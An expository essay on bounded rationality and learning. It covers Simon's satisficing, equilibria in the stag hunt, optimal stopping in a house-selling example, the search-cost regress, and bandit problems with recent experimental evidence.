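# Bounded rationality and learning: how people with limited minds reach an equilibrium, or fail to

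## What fully rational models assume, and the questions they leave open

Bounded rationality is sensible choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s for his plan to replace the perfectly rational decision maker of economic theory with one whose knowledge and computing power resemble those of real organisms. The subject now also includes games, which are situations where each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Game theorists usually assume that players reach an equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. We need a fairly exact picture of the model Simon objected to before we can ask how people with limited minds could reach an equilibrium, and why they sometimes don't.

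### Choosing alone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a perfectly rational agent as one who has complete information about the options, foresees the consequences of each, and can work out which is best, however complicated the problem. When chance affects the outcome, the agent ranks options by expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected payoff of €5. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the expected payoff falls to zero.

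Payoffs can be any numbers that reflect how much the agent likes each outcome, not just amounts of money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in 1944 that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences meet three conditions. The person can rank all options in a consistent order, never counts one outcome as infinitely better than another, and does not reverse a preference between two gambles when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. The theorem applies to anyone who chooses consistently in these ways, even if they never calculate the payoffs in their head.

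The probabilities are the agent's beliefs, and a fully rational agent revises them by Bayesian updating. The agent weights each hypothesis by multiplying its old probability by the probability of what the agent has just seen if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose a hunter has a new partner who is either keen, and goes after stag on 90% of days, or wary, and does so on 30%. She thinks the two equally likely. On the first day he goes after stag, so "keen" now has weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and "wary" has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Her belief that he is keen rises from 50% to 0.45/0.60, or 75%. Her estimate of the chance that he will go after stag tomorrow rises from 60% to 75%.

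Most interesting decisions come in a series, which makes the assumptions more demanding. The rational agent follows an optimal policy, a complete plan that specifies which action maximises expected total payoff after every possible history. If each day brings one of two pieces of news, a plan for thirty daily decisions has to cover 2³⁰ − 1 histories, which is more than a billion. Some problems have a shortcut. In the case of the new partner, only the number of stag days matters, not their order, so the histories reduce to 465 cases. But someone has to notice the shortcut, and many problems don't have one.

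### Two hunters

The hunter above assumes that her partner acts out of habit and doesn't respond to her. If he is instead forming beliefs about her, that assumption is wrong, and the problem becomes a game. The philosopher Brian Skyrms built an example on a story of Rousseau's, in which men hunting a deer are tempted away by a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and is worth 4 to each. Catching a hare takes only one and is worth 3. Whoever hunts stag alone gets nothing. Each cell below gives the row hunter's payoff first.

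| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what one believes the others will do. If a hunter believes that her partner will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a certain payoff of 3. Stag is therefore a best response only if p is at least 3/4. The hunter with the new partner began with p at 60%, so she should have hunted hare. After she sees him hunt stag one day, p is exactly 75% and she has no reason to prefer either action. If he hunts stag a second day, p rises to 84% and she should hunt stag too.

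A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. A cell in the table is therefore an equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching alone. If both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3. Both cells are therefore equilibria. In the other two cells, each player would gain by switching to what the other is hunting, so neither cell is an equilibrium.

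The game has a third equilibrium, in which the hunters use mixed strategies, meaning they choose between actions at random with fixed probabilities. If both hunters go after stag with probability 3/4, each expects 3 from either action, and neither can do better by changing the odds. Each hunter's odds are right only because they make the other indifferent. The economist John Harsanyi called such equilibria potentially unstable, because an indifferent player has no positive reason to keep to the required odds. He said this at a 1994 Nobel seminar, published in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994).

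The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The proof in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) uses an imaginary adjustment rule in which every player shifts some probability towards any action that would do better than the player's current mix. Brouwer's theorem, from topology, guarantees that this rule leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged. This happens only when no player has an action that would do better, so the combination is an equilibrium. The proof does not explain how players would find an equilibrium, or which one they would find when there are several.

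In the stag hunt, hunting stag together looks like the natural choice because it is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. But it is risky, since either hunter may doubt the other and hunt hare instead. Skyrms points out that someone who thinks the partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts hare. This makes hunting hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. The hunters know the rules and the payoffs, and are unsure only about what the other will do, which economists call strategic uncertainty.

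### Choice with mistakes

Exact best responses make for jumpy behaviour. A hunter who is 74% sure of her partner never hunts stag, and one who is 76% sure always does. Real choices are noisier, and a common way to model the noise is logit choice, in which better actions are more likely without being certain. One parameter, λ, measures how sharply payoffs matter. For two actions whose expected payoffs differ by x,

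probability of the better action = 1 / (1 + e^(−λx)).

With a payoff gap of 1 and a sensitivity of 1, this comes to 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. The hunter who thinks her partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare faces this gap, so under logit choice she hunts hare 73% of the time and stag 27%. She would choose each action half the time at λ = 0, and almost always take the better one at very high λ.

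*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the idea to psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger and chose more randomly when the two were close in strength. In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with probability proportional to its strength. The simplest version of his rule uses payoffs as the strengths, but it breaks down when some payoffs are negative, and its predictions change when every option gets the same bonus. The logit formula avoids both problems by using exponentials of the payoffs.

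When one player in a game chooses noisily, the best choice for the others changes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined an equilibrium in which everybody chooses noisily and allows for the noise in the others' choices. In the stag hunt, the probability p of hunting stag must then satisfy p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(4p − 3))). At λ = 1 the only solution is a p of about 6%. Cooperation is this rare because each hunter's lapses make stag less attractive to the other, who then hunts it less often, which makes it less attractive to the first. At λ = 4 there is also a solution with p at about 97%. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that play approaches Nash equilibria as the errors vanish, and that the logit version nearly always selects one of them. In the stag hunt, the path that starts with coin-tossing at λ = 0 leads to hare as λ rises.

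Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok objected in 2008 that an equilibrium with noise of this sort can fit any behaviour in any game if the error distribution can be chosen freely. Goeree and colleagues reply that this is true only of the most general form. Applied work assumes that the errors attached to different actions are independent and follow the same distribution, which means players can never choose the worse of two actions more than half the time. That seems a fair answer, though the assumption still allows a wide range of behaviour in some games. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives the higher payoff, it requires only that people cooperate less than half the time. Researchers also fit λ to data, and Goeree and colleagues see no general reason why the value from one experiment should suit another.

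### Describing, advising and setting a standard

Whether a rational model's poor fit to behaviour counts against it depends on what the model is for. A model can be used to describe what people do, to advise them on what to do, or to set the standard for judging how well they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with arithmetic. The axioms of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano set the standard for a correct sum, a school curriculum is advice suited to children's minds, and a psychologist's account describes how people actually add. Children's mistakes don't show that the axioms are wrong, although the axioms would be a poor place to start teaching arithmetic.

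The three can differ just as easily in decision theory. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop modern expected utility theory, imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so to comply fully with the theory they must compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. This is fine as a standard for the right answer but wasteful as advice. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that trying to include it would lead to paradox, but he could not prove this.

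Nash equilibrium had a mixed reception on the same grounds. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, recounts that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose 1957 textbook introduced many readers to game theory, rejected it as advice because a game with several equilibria yields no clear recommendation. They allowed that it might describe people who had settled by trial and error into habits that no one gains by leaving. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had been harsher in 1953. He thought it unwise to play one's part in an equilibrium when the other player might do something else. The stag hunter who trusts the theory and comes home with nothing illustrates this risk. Hurwicz also didn't think equilibrium described real behaviour, except in competitive markets.

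### Two charges, and two routes to equilibrium

One criticism of fully rational models is that they require too much of people, who must form complete plans over enormous numbers of possible histories and, in games, beliefs about other people's beliefs. Simon's answer includes satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard. The best-known defence of fully rational models is Milton Friedman's argument that competition removes firms that fail to maximise profit, so the survivors behave as if they had solved the problem, however their managers actually made decisions. This may well justify using the models to describe behaviour, but only where some process does weed out mistakes, and that has to be shown case by case.

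The other criticism is that the models often leave open which equilibrium occurs. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help, because two very intelligent players in the stag hunt would still have to guess what the other will do. Payoff dominance gives them a hint, since one equilibrium is better for both, but not every game has such an equilibrium. In an example from Nash's 1951 paper, one equilibrium gives the players payoffs of 1 and 2 and another gives them 2 and 1, so each player prefers a different one. Nash remarked that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" the first, but gave no details of the tests.

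How serious these charges are depends on how players are supposed to reach an equilibrium. The two main routes are reasoning and adaptation, which the essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* calls the high and low roads. Nash sketched both in his 1950 doctoral thesis but, according to Kuhn and colleagues, in none of his other publications.

On the first route, players reach equilibrium by reasoning. Nash argued that a rational prediction of rational play should be unique, that the players should be able to deduce it, and that knowing it should give nobody a reason to depart from it. Such a prediction must be a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise at least one player would do better by departing. The argument requires the players to know the full structure of the game, and it assumes that the prediction is unique. It therefore doesn't apply to the stag hunt, where players who expected either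 "both hunt stag" or "both hunt hare" would have no reason to depart from it.

The second route is what Nash called the mass-action interpretation. Participants need not know the whole game or be capable of complex reasoning. They only "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages" of the actions open to them. Each role in the game has a large population, and one member of each, drawn at random, plays each round. If the share of each population taking each action is stable, people learn from experience which actions do best and stop using the others. When everyone uses only actions that are best against the prevailing shares, those shares form an equilibrium. A mixed strategy then doesn't require anybody to randomise, since "stag with probability 3/4" can mean that three in four hunters go after stag.

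Nash assumed that the shares were stable and did not show that learning makes them so. The economist Jörgen Weibull partly filled this gap at the 1994 seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published. If people sometimes take up better actions that nobody currently uses, any state in which the population stops changing is a Nash equilibrium. If people only copy one another, a population can get stuck in a bad habit because there is nobody doing better to copy. Even then, any state that withstands small disturbances is a Nash equilibrium. Neither result guarantees that the population stops changing, and *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes some populations that cycle indefinitely.

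Having several equilibria is less of a problem when people reach equilibrium by learning, because the population's past behavior can determine which one it reaches. If more than three-quarters of the hunters already hunt stag, stag yields more and the rest have reason to switch to it. Below three-quarters, hare yields more, and learning leads the stag hunters to switch to hare.

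## Selling a house: Simon's alternative to finding the best option

Experience can also replace calculation when a person faces no opponent. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) uses the running example of someone selling a house, who has to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. Each morning she sets an acceptance price. She sells if an offer beats it, and otherwise sets a new price the next morning.

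### The best price to hold out for

In an appendix, Simon worked out what a fully rational seller would do. Her acceptance price today should equal what she can expect to get if she refuses today's offer and follows the best plan from tomorrow. With a higher price she would refuse offers better than waiting, and with a lower one she would accept offers worse than waiting. In his 1953 draft for the RAND Corporation, Simon already used the house example but left finding the best price for a later paper.

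The appendix has no figures, so suppose that the seller has five days and gets one offer a day. Each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, regardless of earlier offers, and she must accept the offer on the fifth day. We can find her best acceptance prices by working backward from that day. The last offer will be $15,000 on average, so on day four she should accept anything above $15,000. Half of all offers exceed that price, and those average $17,500. The other half of the time, she waits and expects $15,000. Before she sees the day-four offer, she can therefore expect $16,250, so on day three she should accept anything above that amount.

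The same step works for each earlier day. If she can expect v from tomorrow onwards, then this morning, before seeing today's offer, she can expect

v + (20,000 − v)² / 20,000.

The second term is the value of one more offer. It equals the chance that the offer beats v, multiplied by the average amount by which it beats v when it does. Repeating the step gives acceptance prices of about $17,417, $16,953, $16,250 and $15,000 for the first four days, and an expected sale price of about $17,751. The acceptance price falls each day because fewer offers remain.

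Once the seller has these four numbers, she only has to compare each offer with the day's price. But to find them, Simon pointed out, she needs "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of offers on every remaining day, which few people selling a house have. If her information is wrong, she can calculate correctly and still do badly. Suppose she believes that offers range from $15,000 to $25,000. All her acceptance prices are then $5,000 higher, and even the lowest is $20,000. She refuses everything for four days and takes whatever is offered on the fifth, which is $15,000 on average, the same as she would have averaged by taking the first offer.

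### A cruder seller

Simon thought a realistic seller would not calculate probabilities. She assumes there is some price at which she could certainly sell in the end, sets her first acceptance price quite high, and raises or lowers it in response to offers until she accepts one. An even simpler seller would pick one acceptance price and stick to it. The table compares several rules in the five-day example, where the seller always takes any offer on the last day.

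| Rule for the first four days | Expected sale price |
|---|---|
| Best price for each day | $17,751 |
| Always $16,500 | $17,670 |
| Start at $19,000 and come down $1,000 a day | $17,531 |
| Always $19,000 | $16,548 |
| Take the first offer | $15,000 |
| Best prices for a market $5,000 higher | $15,000 |

Sticking to $16,500 earns the seller $81 less on average than the best plan, a loss of less than half of one per cent. Any fixed price between about $14,800 and $18,100 brings her within $500 of the best plan. A fixed price of $19,000 costs her about $1,200, because about two times in three she gets no offer that high in the first four days and has to take whatever comes on the fifth. A simple rule can come very close to the best plan, but only if the seller sets a sensible standard.

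Stopping there would be a little unfair to the rational model, because the seller had to know the market to see that $16,500 was sensible. A seller who doesn't know the range of offers might well start at $19,000. If she then lowers her price by $1,000 after each day without a sale, she recovers about four-fifths of what she would have lost by holding at $19,000, without using any probabilities.

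### Good enough

The house was one example of Simon's more general proposal that people often sort outcomes into two groups, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, or into three, such as win, draw and loss, instead of giving every outcome its own payoff. The seller might count any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. Psychologists call this boundary an aspiration level. With payoffs this simple, the seller can accept a satisfactory offer without comparing it with others. Simon called this satisficing from 1956.

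One objection is that this two-way split treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though anyone would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at once, and that the split approximates her real preferences if extra money matters much less to her beyond a certain point. He claimed only that simplified payoffs suit situations like these. A seller who did have both offers at once and ignored the difference would be making a mistake.

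Satisficing also helps when an option has several features that are hard to weigh against each other. Simon's example is a choice between jobs that differ in salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. A person who satisfices needs only a minimum for each feature, and doesn't have to work out how much salary a better climate is worth, as she would if she were maximising.

Simon used chess to try to measure how much effort this saves. White looks for a clearly won position some moves ahead, picks a move that might lead there, and checks Black's possible replies. If Black has a way out, White tries another move. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. In the two middle-game positions he experimented with, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

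The estimate rests on only two positions, but later research on expert players supports it. Simon reported in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) that experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before making a move, citing research begun by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. The paper explains that such a narrow search can succeed because experts remember many common patterns of pieces and ways to exploit them, so they can recognise a promising position without calculating everything that might follow.

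### Standards that rise and fall

If the standard is too high, no option may meet it, and if it is too low, almost any option will. Simon's remedy was to let this standard, the aspiration level, rise when a person finds satisfactory options easily and fall when they are hard to find. If it keeps falling, some option will eventually meet it, and as it rises, fewer options do. In *Simon's bounded rationality*, Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) apply this to the house seller. Several offers just short of her minimum may encourage her to raise it, while a run of low bids may lead her to settle for less.

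People can also respond to failure by looking for more options. Simon thought persistent people would do more of this and lower their standards less. He had given students and friends a problem in which the payoff depended heavily on an event whose probability they couldn't work out. They disliked the option that could bring either a very large profit or ruin, and they tried to invent safer alternatives instead of choosing from the list.

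Simon called the rule for adjusting aspirations "a vague principle" and did not settle on a formula. Reinhard Selten, a German economist who shared the 1994 Nobel Prize with Nash and Harsanyi, developed the idea into aspiration adaptation theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person has several goals that she can't combine into a single score, and an aspiration level for each. One option is better than another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. She raises or lowers each aspiration level depending on what the available options allow.

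For a long time there was little evidence that people search this way. In 1976 Simon could point to the chess research, a study of an investment trust officer, and a study of how graduating management students looked for jobs. He admitted that he had few newer examples from outside the laboratory.

### An organism looking for food

The 1955 paper is mostly about the person choosing. A year later, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon considered the surroundings and asked how simple a creature could be and still survive. His answer was an organism that wanders through a branching maze, sees a little way ahead, and heads for food when it sees some. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, he retells the model as a short story about Hugo, a man who lives alone in an enormous castle. Every room has four or five exits with glass doors, and a few rooms contain a meal.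 Hugo can see five or six rooms ahead but can never go back. When he is hungry, he looks through each door in turn. If he sees a meal, he walks to it. Otherwise he goes to another room and looks again.

An example with numbers that are not Simon's shows why this works. Suppose every room has four exits, Hugo sees five rooms deep, the paths never rejoin, and one room in a thousand has food. Each time he enters a new room, 4⁵ or 1,024 more rooms come into view, and the chance that at least one has food is about 64%. The chance that he goes ten rooms without seeing food is less than 1 in 25,000. If he couldn't see ahead, he would have to walk through a thousand rooms on average, which would take about a week at ten minutes a room.

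Hugo doesn't need a map, a plan or any probabilities, but his success depends heavily on the castle. If only one room in 10,000 had food, he would go through ten rooms without seeing food in more than a third of his searches. Whether a simple rule is good enough therefore depends on the environment as much as on the rule. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, notes that Simon saw a similarity between his organism and the simple robots that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built, which found their own way around.

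Food is easy enough to find in the castle that Hugo spends only about three hours a day looking for it. One day he finds a table with rye bread, realises he would prefer white, and walks on. As his tastes develop, his searches get longer, though at first they only use up time he would have spent wandering about. Hugo's aspiration level is rising, as Simon described, because he has been finding satisfactory meals easily.

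### Judging the method or the result

Simon later distinguished substantive from procedural rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the person's goals in the circumstances, however they arrived at it, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. A seller who picks $17,417 on the first day because she likes the number has found the best price, but her choice isn't procedurally rational. A seller who drops her price after three poor offers may be deliberating sensibly even if her new price isn't the best one.

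For some problems, the most a person can do is follow a good procedure. Simon's example is a travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through a list of cities. Checking every route would find it, but the number of routes grows so fast that no one could check them all for a long list. Economists had mostly studied the results of decisions, while psychologists had mostly studied the procedures people use to reach them. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that leading economists, including Milton Friedman, had excluded from economics the study of how people actually decide.

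Psychologists came to ask how good people's procedures are. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky looked for the rules of thumb behind people's judgements, largely by finding where those judgements go wrong. Simon described one of their experiments, in which people had to revise a probability given new evidence. Bayesian updating uses both the old probability and the reliability of the evidence, but neither seemed to affect the subjects' estimates. In other experiments, which Ward Edwards reviewed, people made the opposite mistake and changed their minds too little.

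*Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) surveyed "a mountain of experiments" that found systematic errors of this sort. Conlisk concluded that practice and better incentives reduce the errors, but usually only by a limited amount.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues objected to treating rules of thumb mainly as a source of error. They judge a rule by how well it works in the environment where people use it, an idea called ecological rationality. For example, house prices can be predicted from features such as size, age and location. The standard statistical method finds the weights that best fit past sales. A cruder method counts the features in a house's favour, weighting them all equally. When there are only a few past sales, the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gigerenzer's group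 found that simple counting predicted new cases better than fitted weights when samples were small.

People who read a description of a gamble tend to give small probabilities too much weight, but this distortion seems to disappear when people learn the same odds by sampling the outcomes. Some of the errors people make in the laboratory may therefore come from seeing problems in an unfamiliar form.

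The disagreement is partly about which standard to use. A seller who sticks to $16,500 makes the same mistake every time, because her price ought to fall as the deadline approaches, yet she earns almost as much as she would with the best plan. Ecological rationality seems the better standard for rules like hers, which work well where people use them. But it doesn't excuse someone who ignores how reliable the evidence is in a problem simple enough to solve properly. Nor does any simple prediction rule work well everywhere. In one large comparison, nearly every data set had a simple rule that did well on it, but it was not always the same rule. People still have to end up with a rule that suits their problem, just as the seller has to end up with a sensible price.

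### Is satisficing just optimisation with search costs?

Many economists accept that people stop searching before they find the best option, but see no need for a new theory to explain it. A rational person stops when another look isn't worth the time and money it would take. George Stigler analysed search this way in 1961, and economists still often treat bounded rationality as maximising under extra constraints.

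Suppose the seller has no deadline, but each day of waiting costs her the same amount. She is in the same position every morning, so her best acceptance price never changes. It is the price at which one more offer is worth what a day's wait costs. By the earlier formula, one more offer is worth 3,500²/20,000, or $612.50, to someone holding out for $16,500. The stubborn seller with her single price therefore behaves exactly like an optimiser who loses $612.50 a day by waiting. An economist who saw only which offers she took and refused couldn't tell which she was.

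Search costs can often be chosen to make the two theories agree, but their predictions differ when conditions change. Suppose sellers hear reliable news that all offers will be $5,000 higher from tomorrow. The optimiser raises her price by $5,000 at once. A satisficer who goes by experience raises hers only after some better offers have come in, and might accept a poor one first.

Simon also thought the objection assumed knowledge that people lack. He accepted that if a person knew the cost of finding further options, and could measure it in the same units as the payoffs, there would be an optimal amount of searching. But he argued that people generally know neither the costs nor how to weigh one kind of payoff against another.

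A deeper difficulty is that weighing up costs also takes time and effort. In the five-day example, working out the best prices gains the seller $81 over sticking to $16,500. If the work would take an afternoon that she values at more than $81, she shouldn't bother. But she can't know that the gain is $81 until she has done the work. She could first estimate whether the calculation is worthwhile, but that takes time too, and she might wonder whether the estimate is worth making. As early as 1954, Savage suspected that any attempt to account for the effort of thinking would end in "fruitless and endless regression".

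Conlisk set out the regress in stages, starting with the original problem P, here the choice of acceptance prices. Solving P takes effort, so deciding how much effort to spend on it is a new problem, F(P). Solving F(P) takes effort too, which gives F(F(P)), and so on. Each problem leaves out the effort of solving it. F(P) will often be more complicated than P, so it is odd to assume that somebody who can't solve P can solve F(P).

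Conlisk saw no reason to expect that, in most cases, the sequence would settle down so that each stage mattered less than the last and little was lost by stopping early. He still recommended that economists stop at F(P) for practical purposes. In his version, a person starts from a rule of thumb that takes no effort, and each unit of thinking tends to move her decision closer to the best one. If thinking takes no effort she reaches the best decision, if it takes a great deal she keeps the rule of thumb, and otherwise she ends up in between. Conlisk defended this as a useful compromise but didn't claim that it escapes the regress.

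The regress argument refutes the idea that all behaviour rests on optimisation, since at some point people have to act on a rule they didn't choose by optimising. But it doesn't show that the rule is satisficing, and it isn't evidence that models with search costs predict badly. Such a model might predict very well in the house example with no deadline.

A more recent approach, resource-rational analysis, keeps optimisation but leaves it to researchers, who work out the best use of a person's limited computation. In a closely related proposal from 2014, Richard Lewis, Andrew Howes and Satinder Singh specify the task, the limits of the mind performing it, and what counts as success. They then look for the procedure that would do best within those limits, which could turn out to be satisficing. The person being studied only has to follow the procedure, so she never faces the regress.

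But then something must have given her a good procedure. Evolution and learning are the usual candidates. They are plausible for seeing and moving, where experiments have found people to be close to optimal, but less plausible for selling houses. Conlisk asked when people could learn the right amount of thinking to do. Under his conditions, they must face a long series of problems that stay hard enough for the effort of thinking to matter. The best amount of thinking must be the same for each problem, and people must actually find it. Someone who sells two or three houses in a lifetime has little chance to learn this way.

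## Choosing between slot machines: how people learn by trial

People choose restaurants, suppliers and routes to work repeatedly, and each time they learn something about the option they took. The standard model of this kind of learning is the bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A player faces several machines, each of which pays out with its own fixed probability. She doesn't know the probabilities and can learn about a machine only by pulling its lever. William Thompson posed the problem in 1933 to ask how doctors could quickly find the better of two treatments.

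On each pull, the player can choose the machine that looks best so far (exploiting) or try another that might be better (exploring). A fully rational player weighs the two exactly. Most people seem to do something simpler, though researchers disagree about what.

### Why explore at all?

Suppose the player has two pulls, and each win pays 1. She knows that one machine pays out 55% of the time. She knows nothing about the other, so she treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives it an expected rate of 50%. If she cares only about the next pull, she will choose the familiar machine both times and expect to win 1.10 in total.

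If she tries the unknown machine first, she expects only 0.50 from that pull, but she also learns something. When all rates are equally likely at the start, Bayesian updating gives a machine with s wins and f losses an expected rate of

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

One win therefore raises her estimate of the unknown machine's rate to 2/3, and she pulls it again. One loss lowers it to 1/3, and she goes back to the familiar machine. Her expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.55, or about 1.108. This is slightly more than the 1.10 she would expect from pulling the familiar machine twice, so she should explore.

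The gain is less than a hundredth of a win, but exploring becomes more attractive in longer games because the player has more time to benefit from a good discovery. With two pulls, exploring is worthwhile only if the familiar machine wins less than 5/9 of the time (55.6%). With three pulls, the limit rises to 13/22 (59.1%). Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, adds that the unknown machine must have some chance of being better and the player must be able to go back if it isn't.

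The same reasoning breaks ties. A machine with three wins in six pulls has an expected win rate of 50%, the same as an untried machine. But a player with two pulls left expects 1.083 wins if she starts with the untried machine and 1.028 if she starts with the other. One result changes her estimate of the untried machine much more, so it helps her more in choosing the second pull.

### Working backward through every record

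For a longer game, the player can find the optimal policy by backward induction, the method that gave the house seller her acceptance prices. Before the last pull there is nothing left to learn for, so she takes the machine with the higher expected rate. At every earlier pull, a machine with an expected rate of m is worth

m × (1 + value of the record after a win) + (1 − m) × (value of the record after a loss).

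She works this out for each machine and plays the one with the highest value. The house seller needed only one number a day, because she couldn't learn anything about later offers from past ones. The bandit player learns from every result, so she needs a number for every possible record of wins and losses.

Over 25 pulls on two machines, a player might have to choose after any of about 375 trillion histories. The order of the results doesn't matter, so these reduce to 20,475 distinct records. Adding a third machine raises the number of records to 593,775. A computer can easily handle either number of records, but nobody works through them in their head.

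In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones found a shortcut for games with no fixed last pull and the same chance of ending after each one. Each machine gets a score, now called its Gittins index, that depends only on its own record, and the best choice is always the machine with the highest score. To calculate the score, we suppose that the player pulls only that machine and can stop whenever she likes, depending on the results. Each rule for when to stop gives a ratio of expected wins to expected pulls, both of which allow for the chance that the game ends before she stops. The index is the highest ratio that any stopping rule can achieve.

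An untried machine has an index of about 0.70 if the game has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each pull, and about 0.76 if the chance is one in twenty. The player should therefore try it before returning to a machine that she knows pays out 65% of the time, even though she expects the untried machine to pay out only 50% of the time.

With the index, the player needs only 325 numbers for the first 25 pulls, however many machines there are. But in *Simple Models of Discrete Choice and Their Performance in Bandit Experiments*, Gans, Knox and Croson (2007) describe the index as "tremendously difficult to calculate" when players are learning the odds. The index also does not work in general when the player knows which pull will be the last.

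### When the machines change

Gittins's result also assumes that a machine stays the same while nobody is playing it, but restaurants and suppliers change even when we aren't using them. If the machines can change between pulls, the problem is called a restless bandit, and it is much harder. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, proved that finding the best policy for restless bandits is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long that takes. Computer scientists don't expect to find a fast general method for any problem this hard.

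The result holds even if nothing is random and the player can see the state of every machine and knows exactly how each one will change. She then has nothing to learn, but planning is still intractable. The result applies to general methods for problems of any size, so a particular problem with two machines may be easy, and a good approximation may be enough. Still, it makes optimal play a doubtful description of how people cope with a changing world in general.

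### Drawing tickets from boxes

Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, compared people's choices with the optimal ones in the version of the problem where the odds stay fixed. They recruited 215 American college students online and gave each of them 30 bandit problems. The machines were boxes of 1,000 red and blue tickets, and a red ticket was worth 50 cents. The students knew that the computer had set the number of red tickets in each box at random, with every number from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. Each student was in one of four treatments, which had either two or three boxes and either exactly 25 draws per problem or a 4% chance of ending after each draw, for an average of 25.

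Some earlier experiments didn't tell players how the odds were set, or misled them. Gans and colleagues, for instance, told players that each machine had won two of three earlier trials, when the true rates ranged from 15% to 65%. Hudja and Woods told players truthfully how the odds were set, which makes it possible to work out what a rational player would have done. The screen also showed each box's wins and losses so far, so poor memory can't explain much of the players' mistakes.

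In all four treatments, the students picked the best box less often than an optimal player would. They also experimented more, meaning that they drew more often from a box with a lower expected rate than another. They switched too often when there were three boxes, but not when there were two.

Despite this result, the students' choices between boxes with the same expected rate suggest that they did not value information too highly. In such a tie, an optimal player would choose the box she knew less about, unless it was the last draw. In the two-box treatments, students who had not just drawn from the less-known box chose it in less than 20% of ties. A reluctance to switch may partly explain this, since choosing the less-known box meant leaving the other one. Even so, people who were experimenting mainly to gain information would surely have chosen it more often.

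The students also reacted too strongly to the latest result. An optimal player never leaves a box straight after a win, because a win only raises her opinion of a box she already thought was the best choice, but the students occasionally did. They were also more likely to switch after a loss than after a win. That is sensible in itself, but it remained true when Hudja and Woods compared cases where the boxes had the same overall records.

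### Rules that fit the choices

Hudja and Woods fitted 14 rules from earlier research to each student's choices. They scored each rule on how well it predicted the choices, with a penalty for extra parameters. Two kinds of rule scored far better than the rest, and the optimal policy was not one of them.

The simpler of the two is win-stay lose-shift. In its strict form, the player repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. Strict players never settle down. If one machine pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%, they spend only 60% of their pulls on the better one, however long they play. They win 52% of the time, against 50% for choosing at random and 60% for always choosing the better machine. The version that fitted the students is less rigid:

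chance of switching = a after a win, and b after a loss,

where a and b are fixed for each person. The rest of the record makes no difference.

The other is reinforcement learning, in which people more often choose actions that have paid well. In one version, which Alvin Roth and Ido Erev applied to games in 1995, each machine starts with a strength, and every payoff is added to the strength of the machine that produced it. The chance of choosing a machine is its share of the total strength. If two machines both start at 1 and one pays out 1, the chance of choosing that machine next rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

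Another version, which goes back to the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, keeps a running value V for each machine. After a reward R from the chosen machine,

new V = old V + α(R − old V),

and the player then uses logit choice on the values. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the latest result counts. Suppose V is 0.5 and α is 0.2. A win followed by a loss takes V to 0.6 and then to 0.48, while a loss followed by a win takes it to 0.4 and then to 0.52. A Bayesian who knew that the odds were fixed would have the same belief in both cases.

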